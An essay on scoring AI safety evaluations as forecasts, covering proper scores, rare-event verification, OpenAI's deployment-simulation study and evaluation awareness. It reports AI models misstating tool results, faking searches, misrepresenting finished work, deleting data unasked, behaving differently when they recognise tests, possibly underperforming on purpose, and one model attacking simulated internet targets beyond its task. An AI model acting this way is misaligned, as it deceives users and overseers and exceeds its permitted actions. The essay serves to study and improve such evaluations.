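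Poor reliability is also easier to fix than poor resolution. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on even days, and a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. The probabilities are wrong, but they separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, so a listener who has kept records can correct them. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast, as it arrives, with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast improves the Brier score in the long run by the whole reliability term. Similarly, if a developer's "20%" claims have come true 30% of the time, readers can treat the next one as 30%. They can't do anything similar for a developer who says the same thing about every model.

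### What "cannot rule out" leaves out

OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra is compatible with a 2% chance and with a 60% chance. No later finding could prove it wrong, because it would be true whether or not Astra had the capability. A forecast of 5% would get a Brier score of 0.90 if Astra had the capability and 0.0025 if it didn't, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25 either way. Without a number, nobody can score a developer's judgement or find out whether it is improving.

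Readers do learn from the wording that the developer will take precautions as if the capability were present. But the developer could announce that decision and also record the probability behind it.

A rough judgement is easier to check when it is stated as a number. Evaluators might object that they have no precise probability to give, and that a number would make their judgement look more scientific than it is. But the forecasters in the laboratory trial on novices were also making rough judgements, and because they gave numbers, the trial could show how far they had overestimated the AI group's performance. The same result would not have contradicted the claim that "AI may help some novices". An evaluator who can't choose between 10% and 30% can write down both and have both scored.

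A single developer makes too few threshold judgements to test, so it would make sense to pool them. If ten developers each released four models a year and judged three capabilities for each, they would produce 120 judgements a year. That is enough to find large errors within a year, if the judgements are reasonably independent. For this to work, each developer would have to record several things before anyone knows the outcome:

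| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The model breaks into a named cyber range at least once in ten runs |
| Conditions | Starts outside the network, safeguards off, 100 million tokens per run |
| Model | The exact checkpoint and harness |
| Probability | 30% |
| Deadline | Six months after release |
| Who decides | A testing institute that didn't make the forecast |
| Reference forecast | The previous model's result in the same test |

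If a claim doesn't state its conditions, people can argue afterwards about whether a success with ten times the budget counts. The institute would also have to check every claim, because checking only the alarming ones would distort the frequencies. Judgements about easy and hard thresholds need separate scores, because pooling them would show false skill, as it does for the two islands in Hamill and Juras's example.

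A proper score gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they care about their score. A developer may care more about how "30% likely to help make a biological weapon" would look in a newspaper. Having an outside body hold the numbers until the deadline would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

### Scores that break down when events are rare

Most of the events that worry evaluators are rare, and common scores work poorly for rare events. *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 scores for yes-or-no forecasts and classes eight of them as dependent on how often the event happens.

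As an illustration, take a forecaster who announces an event exactly as often as it occurs, but catches a smaller share of events as they become rarer:

| How often the event happens | Share caught | Accuracy | Threat score | Peirce score | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 25% | 98.5% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 99.8% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

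As an event gets rarer, accuracy approaches 100% while the threat score and the Peirce score approach zero, so all three mostly reflect how rare the event is. The Brier score has the same weakness. If an event happens once in a thousand cases, a forecaster who always says 0% gets an almost perfect score of 0.001.

Ferro and Stephenson designed the extremal dependence index in the last column for this situation. If H is the share of events that the forecaster caught and F is the share of non-events that drew a false alarm, the index is

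(ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

The score compares logarithms, so it doesn't have to shrink to zero when H and F both do. But it can look fairly good even when most alarms are false, as in the bottom row of the table, where seven out of eight are.

Zhao and colleagues prefer a score based on ranking. It takes the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen non-event, and rescales it so that guessing scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. In their tests, the score was fairly insensitive to how rare the events were, but it doesn't measure reliability, so a forecaster who divided every probability by ten would get the same score.

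### The forecaster's dilemma

People often wait until after a disaster to ask whether anyone predicted it. In 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce a general problem, which is that if forecasters are judged only after disasters, their best strategy is always to predict one.

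A simulation of 10,000 outcomes demonstrates this. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average and always forecasts it. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to every forecast.

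| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does best on the extreme cases despite being by far the worst overall. The perfect forecaster looks too cautious on those cases because outcomes are usually extreme when the unpredictable part happens to be large. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its demand forecast was too low. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low on days chosen because the shop sold out.

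The effect weakens as events become more predictable, and in Lerch and colleagues' simulation it disappears when the unpredictable part is small. They also found it in real data when they compared four models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The model that was best overall did worse than a simpler one when they scored only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total.

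Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. A reliability diagram does this by showing, for example, how often it rained on all the days when a forecaster said 80%.

The same thing could happen with warnings about AI. Imagine 100 new models, of which five turn out to be dangerous. An alarmist gives every model a 90% chance of being dangerous. A careful evaluator gives 20% to 20 models, four of which are dangerous, and 1% to the other 80, one of which is. If people look back only at the five dangerous models, the alarmist looks better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against the careful evaluator's 0.71. Over all 100 models, the careful evaluator does better, scoring 0.04 against the alarmist's 0.77. After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, anyone who wants to know who predicted it should also check what the same people said about models that caused no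 trouble. A developer who reviews only the releases that went well makes the opposite mistake and rewards evaluators for giving every model a low probability of being dangerous.

### How the scoring rule changed the winner

These choices matter a great deal in a recent dispute over AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. AI models often beat physics-based models on average, but rare extremes are harder to judge. In the preprint *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) argued that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking weather.

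The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), compares several AI models with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model. It uses cases from 2020 that broke local records for 1979–2017, including 162,751 heat records. Many of these belong to the same heatwaves, so there are far fewer independent cases. HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every forecast range, although most of the AI models forecast temperature better over the whole year.

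Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting observed records could favour a model that predicts too many records, so they added other checks. In one, they used only cases where both HRES and the AI model GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But this check leaves out every false alarm that only one of the models raised. Loveday and Hertneky had already criticised the preprint for selecting cases by forecasts and observations together, which doesn't avoid the dilemma. A comparison that counted false alarms is stronger evidence for HRES. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the models to catch the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's alarms were correct. However, they scored HRES and GraphCast against different estimates of the actual weather.

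Other teams reached the opposite conclusion. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated each model's forecasts before scoring them and found that AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

Zhang then joined some of these researchers in a study that explains much of the disagreement. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, scored the same set of forecasts for 2022 in several ways. HRES generally won when they looked only at records that had occurred. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES was clearly the worst at longer ranges. The figures for heat records show why:

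| Model | Records missed | Alarms that were false | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

Developers usually train AI weather models to minimise average error, which encourages forecasts near the middle of the possible range. The AI models forecast too few heat records and HRES too many, so HRES does better on a score that ignores false alarms, and the AI models do better on one that penalises them heavily. When Biegert and colleagues split the weighted score into parts like Murphy's, the models had similar resolution. Most of the difference came from poor calibration, which users can partly correct.

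Wessel and colleagues think the comparison was unfair because HRES produces one possible course of the weather, while these AI models estimate an average. They instead compared two AI models that issue probabilities with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For record heat three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the ensemble's. Records happened 1.48 times as often as the ensemble predicted, but almost exactly as often as the better AI model predicted.

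Even this result depends on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contains about 623,000 record-breaking cases and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. The AI models clearly won when scored against one reconstruction, but results were mixed against the other. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the AI models. If two weather reconstructions can differ this much on which temperature records were broken, two laboratories could easily disagree about whether a model can "significantly help" a novice, so a pool of threshold judgements would need one set of rules for making them.

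### What threshold-weighted scores can and cannot fix

A threshold-weighted score concentrates on extreme outcomes without selecting the cases where they happened. Suppose the outcome is the number of steps that a model completes in a simulated attack. Every threshold gives a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model completes at least 24 steps, and a forecast for each question has a Brier score. Adding up these scores over all thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score. The weighted version multiplies each one by a weight *w* first:

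∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise.

For AISI's 32-step network, an evaluator might score forecasts only on whether a model reaches step 24 and step 32, with lower scores being better. A careful forecaster puts the chances at 50% and 20%, and an alarmist at 95% and 90%. If the model completes all 32 steps, the alarmist scores 0.01 and the careful forecaster 0.89. But if it stops at step 10, the alarmist scores 1.71 and the careful forecaster 0.29. Scoring the runs that fall short as well as those that succeed therefore penalizes exaggeration.

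In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, weighting the score towards high outcomes put the perfect forecaster back in first place, with a score of 0.018 compared with 0.575 for the extremist (lower is better). Weighting can also detect differences in skill that average error does not. Loveday and Hertneky cite an earlier study in which meteorologists and automated forecasts had similar average temperature errors, but a weighted score showed that the meteorologists were better at forecasting extremes.

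Someone still has to choose the weights, so a proper score can reflect a preference that its users don't share. The weighted squared error in the dispute over weather models penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. That weighting would be a strange choice for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, where a miss could do more harm than a false alarm.

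Weighting also can't make up for a lack of events. Lerch and colleagues point out that if no outcome passes the threshold, the best score goes to whoever gave such outcomes the lowest probability. The same is true of the plain Brier score if the forecasts concern only the rare event. Suppose one evaluator gives each of 50 models a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, another gives each 0.1%, and 1% is correct. There is a 61% chance that no catastrophe happens, in which case the evaluator who was wrong by a factor of ten gets the better score. It would take about 300 models to bring that chance below 5%, and about three of them would be expected to cause catastrophes. Evaluators can instead score forecasts of milder, more frequent events, such as a model reaching step 24 of a simulated attack, but they would then need separate evidence that people who forecast those well can also forecast catastrophes.

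## Has any AI evaluation been verified as a forecast?

At least one AI evaluation has been verified as a forecast, but it predicted how often a model would misbehave in ordinary conversations, not whether the model could do something dangerous. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI predicted its own models' misbehaviour and then compared the predictions with real use. The misbehaviour was minor, such as inventing a fact or insulting somebody, and common enough to count.

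### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method starts with past conversations between people and an older model. The researchers pick one of the user's messages at random and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. If the grader flags 15 replies in 100,000 for hate, that rate is the forecast.

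After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real replies. The team therefore has a forecast and an observation of the same quantity in the same units, which is rare in AI evaluation.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, outside software that uses the models, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

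The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after the releases. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are a better test. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set, which became the main forecasts, on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the main forecasts were blind.

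### How good were the forecasts?

Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
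| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were off by a median factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst miss was for calculator hacking, where a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it were searching. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

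Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Pooling them inflates apparent skill, as Hamill and Juras showed by pooling forecasts for a warm island and a cold one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a persistence forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

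Williams and colleagues made persistence one of their two reference forecasts. They scored both methods with a logarithmic score. If the forecast rate is *p* and a share *q* of the real replies showed the behaviour, the score is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The score is proper, like the Brier score, and lower is better. The simulation beat persistence in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well 66% of the time.

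Common behaviours dominate this average. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, which worsened the simulation's score more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The simulation would have scored better than persistence if fabricated facts were excluded, but much further behind it if misstated tool results were excluded. Twenty categories are too few for a reliable comparison when one or two of them can reverse the result.

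The other reference was OpenAI's older set of tests, which consists of difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly. The team converted those test results into expected rates by fitting a curve to the three previous models. The comparison covers only the nine categories that the older tests include, and its result changed as the team revised its work:

| Version of the analysis | Better than persistence | Better than the older tests |
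|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, after release but blind | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with errors corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues found two errors after seeing the outcomes. One had weakened the estimates from the older tests. The other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made persistence look much less accurate than it was. Because of these late corrections, they don't treat the final win over the older tests as confirmed. The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either reference.

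OpenAI puts more weight on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since those matter most for a decision about release. The simulation was closer than persistence, which forecasts no change, for eight of these 11 behaviours but only three of the other nine. But choosing behaviours because their rates changed brings back the forecaster's dilemma, since persistence is certain to look bad on them.

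Choosing cases by the forecast is fairer. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted at least a 1.5-fold change for eight behaviours and was closer than persistence for four of them. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, but they give little reason to trust the simulation over the old rates when it predicts a large change.

The simulation was better than the older tests at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the older tests for seven (54%). Predicting a rise every time would have been right for eight. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any question, so the tests couldn't predict any change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right for nine of the 10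 remaining rates and the older tests for seven. On the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

### Where the errors came from

Such a forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations. Any gap that remained between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates on GPT-5.2's openings with its simulated rates on its own openings shows the effect of using old conversations.

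The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was a separate system for generating replies, which they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove the simulation was realistic.

Tools are harder to simulate than conversation, because files and web search results may have changed since the original exchange. The team studied this problem using about 120,000 runs of coding agents inside OpenAI. Another model made up the tools' responses, because letting a new model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A judge then compared real and simulated runs and tried to identify the real one. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time. The judge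 was wrong 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had extra information, including a copy of the code from the time of the original run, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't.

### Keeping score after the first study

A forum post with the same title as the study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argues that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI estimated misbehaviour rates for its next model before release in the *GPT-5.5* system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI could not fairly check those estimates afterwards because it had changed the simulation too much.

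The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol compare one simulation with another so that any bias common to both cancels out. They predict that, compared with GPT-5.5, disallowed sexual content will rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and Sol will misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. These predictions are specific enough to check, but OpenAI highlighted every change that passed a 10% significance test, without adjusting for the number of tests. If 20 rates stayed the same, about two would pass by chance.

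OpenAI has partly checked one forecast about coding agents. In simulations of use inside the company, seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, were more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then found an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. But some of the conversation openings used in the simulations came from people at OpenAI using an early version of Sol, so this was not entirely a forecast. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks predicts about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol.

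### What the simulation can't detect

Deployment simulation measures what a model does when ordinary people use it, not what it could do for an attacker. A model able to break into a bank would look harmless if nobody in the sample asked it to. The sample also excludes outside software and coding agents, where some of the most serious misuse might happen.

The method also can't reliably detect very rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

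The grader is another weak point because it labels both the forecast and the outcome. If it can't detect a certain kind of lie, it will miss that lie both times and the forecast will still look accurate. It also often relies on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models' reasoning may contain less evidence of it. However, the models seldom took the simulated conversations for tests, so that problem probably affected the forecasts less than it affects ordinary evaluations.

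The team also searched the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. This search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that is a single, fairly common example that the team already knew about. The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, but it could reliably detect only behaviours that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because OpenAI's conversations are private. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made from 100,000 of these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from OpenAI's own data. They were still right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance. An independent institute could therefore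 make rough forecasts, but would need the developer's cooperation to learn the real rates.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of capability scores are easier to check, because developers publish scores with almost every new model. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted what the best models would score on three tests in January 2026. The tests were SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 real programming problems; Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, which has seven machine-learning research problems. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1.

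Their method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The second fits an S-shaped curve that converts ratings into test scores:

rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The team chose this method after testing six on older data by fitting the curves to earlier models and predicting later ones. It was the second most accurate, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, but the most accurate method required data that wasn't available for many new models. Some of these trial forecasts were for only two months ahead, so they gave little indication of how well the method would work over a year.

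Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for a simple harness and, where they had the data, another for the best published harness. The outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also reports the median predictions from a survey of 421 people.

| Test | Best score, late 2024 | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
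|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best-harness forecasts were off by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 on Cybench. A persistence forecast would have been off by 9 and 47 points, which gives the forecasts skill scores, based on absolute error, of 0.34 and 0.66. On RE-Bench the skill score was only 0.23, although the forecast assumed a simple harness and the result may not have come from one. The survey was a stronger reference than persistence, because it did only slightly worse than the formula on the first two tests and predicted the RE-Bench score almost exactly.

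Even these outcomes are a little uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Cybench figure is 32 successes on 39 tasks because Anthropic did not recreate the fortieth.

The largest miss on a percentage scale was on Cybench, the only one of the three that directly tests a dangerous capability. Both the formula and the survey underestimated the score. Some survey respondents had expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. The scenario *AI 2027* instead overestimated progress in ordinary programming. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

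Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that a model would match the expert score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model reached that score by the end of 2025. The outcome fell within the interval, but this is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate because the interval was almost eight years wide.

The survey came closer to dangerous capability claims when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time, but three cases are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill. The ratings are also OpenAI's own judgements about what its models could do, so the survey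 checked forecasts against other forecasts rather than against observed harm.

### Gaps in the evidence for longer forecasts

Forecasts that look further ahead often extend a trend in computing power or test scores. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public evidence for such trends up to August 12, 2026, in a hand-picked sample of 62 AI systems. Studying how a model's time horizon depends on the computing power used to train it requires both figures for the same model. Costa found training compute figures for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven. None of the 35 systems with freely downloadable weights had a METR time horizon.

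METR also produced 52 of the 71 measurements in the sample. These share many tasks and methods, so they aren't 52 independent observations. The sample is incomplete, and the exact shares could differ in a fuller collection.

A change of test can also make an old forecast difficult to score. Seven systems had horizons on both the original and the enlarged version of METR's task set. Costa found that a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to growth of about 2.3 times on the new one. By that estimate, tenfold growth on the old version would appear as about sixteenfold growth on the new one, so a correct forecast would look too low. Seven systems give only a rough estimate of this stretch, and its true size could be close to zero. Detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 systems tested on both versions. Costa recommends choosing such a group, with a wide range of ability,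 before a test changes.

### Dangerous capability claims and later events

Misbehaviour rates and benchmark scores can be verified because somebody measures them again. Claims about what a model could do to a real target have had much less to go on:

| Claim | Later observation | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI models can break into a real company's systems | The break-in at Hugging Face | The claim is true, but the rate is unknown |
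| GPT-6 Astra has Critical hacking ability | It broke into Zero Energy on all 11 completed runs | Part of the claim, on one simulated network |
| GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical | It failed on Zero Energy | The claim, but only in that setup |
| The best models of mid-2025 help novices in the laboratory | The trial with 153 people | Neither a large benefit nor its absence |

Only the first of these observations involved a real target. On July 9, 2026, twelve days before disclosing the break-in, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. Whether the break-in contradicts that claim depends on which models took part and whether Hugging Face's systems count as hardened.

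The claim about Astra is broader than the test that supports it. OpenAI's report describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. Zero Energy is one simulated network, and Astra began with a foothold inside it. Success on several independently built networks, starting from outside them, would match the claim more closely.

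Biology has the least evidence. OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models High for biological and chemical risk, but the laboratory trial used models from a year earlier, and no one appears to have published a comparable trial of the GPT-5.6 models.

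## What changes when the system can recognise a test?

Rain falls on a field the same way whether or not there is a gauge in it. Verifiers rely on this when they treat the weather they measured as typical of the weather they didn't. The same may not be true of AI models. A test reaches a model as text, and the text often looks like a test. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

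Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, though people also use the term for what may follow from that ability. A model that can tell tests from real use may mention the test in its reasoning, change its behaviour, do both or do neither. It could also deliberately score below its true ability, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. Each of these needs its own evidence, since a model can recognise a test without behaving differently.

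### Telling tests from real use

Besides forecasting misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. They collected records of the model in real use, in simulated use (old conversations with a new final reply) and in six groups of traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each record and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

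| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests: scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Alignment tests: cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability test: SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Capability test: AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
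| Capability test: OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |
| Capability test: MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The detector caught nearly every test and mistook about one real conversation in 19 for a test. It relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

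The column with zeros for capability tests counts only awareness of alignment tests, and the detector identified at least 98.9% of the same records. The zeros therefore don't mean that GPT-5.2 took the capability tests for real use. Metagaming is a broader measure but harder to interpret. In one example that OpenAI published, the model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is unclear which it thought it was in.

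Detection rates also depend on the question researchers ask. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than that developer's older ones. But a question that worked well for one model could work badly for another, which lowered some scores by up to 0.08. When asked about the motivation behind records from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never called them tests, but when asked where the same records came from, it called at least 89% of them tests.

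Li and colleagues treat the answer to a direct question as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly and that the question doesn't make the record look more like a test.

Some of this ability is only sensitivity to format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models with freely downloadable weights. On ordinary chat records, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The team then used prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so that a real request could look like a benchmark question. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds a similar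 weakness in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

If a model refuses more requests when they are formatted like an exam, an exam-style test will overstate how often it refuses other requests, whether or not the model recognises the test. The cause still affects the remedy, because rewriting the prompts may be enough to fix a formatting problem.

### Silent recognition

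Evaluators often look for awareness by reading a model's reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a probe of a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models they studied. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to questions from an honesty test. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test when given the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like, but with so few mentions, the study had little chance of finding a strong link.

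In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program handles, more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7% in the main model and 65% in a smaller one.

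### Does recognition change behaviour?

One way to study the effect of recognising a test is to tell a model that it is in one. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying that it was a test. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. This suggests that the models hadn't treated the original prompts as tests, because if they had, the note would have made little difference.

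*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites further supporting evidence from experiments in which reasoning about being in a test reduced covert misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning increased it. But a warning can make a model more careful without making it believe that it is in a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

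Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake.

A test of GPT-6 Astra by AISI, described in OpenAI's system card, may be an example. Astra had to solve difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have been given internet access by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs it went beyond the challenge and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the environment was fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence that it would attack real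 targets.

AISI hasn't settled this, and it points out that a model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies described parts of a real environment as simulated before they broke their limits. Mistaking real use for a test could be common because tests are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, OpenAI's detector would flag about 54 real conversations for every test it correctly flagged.

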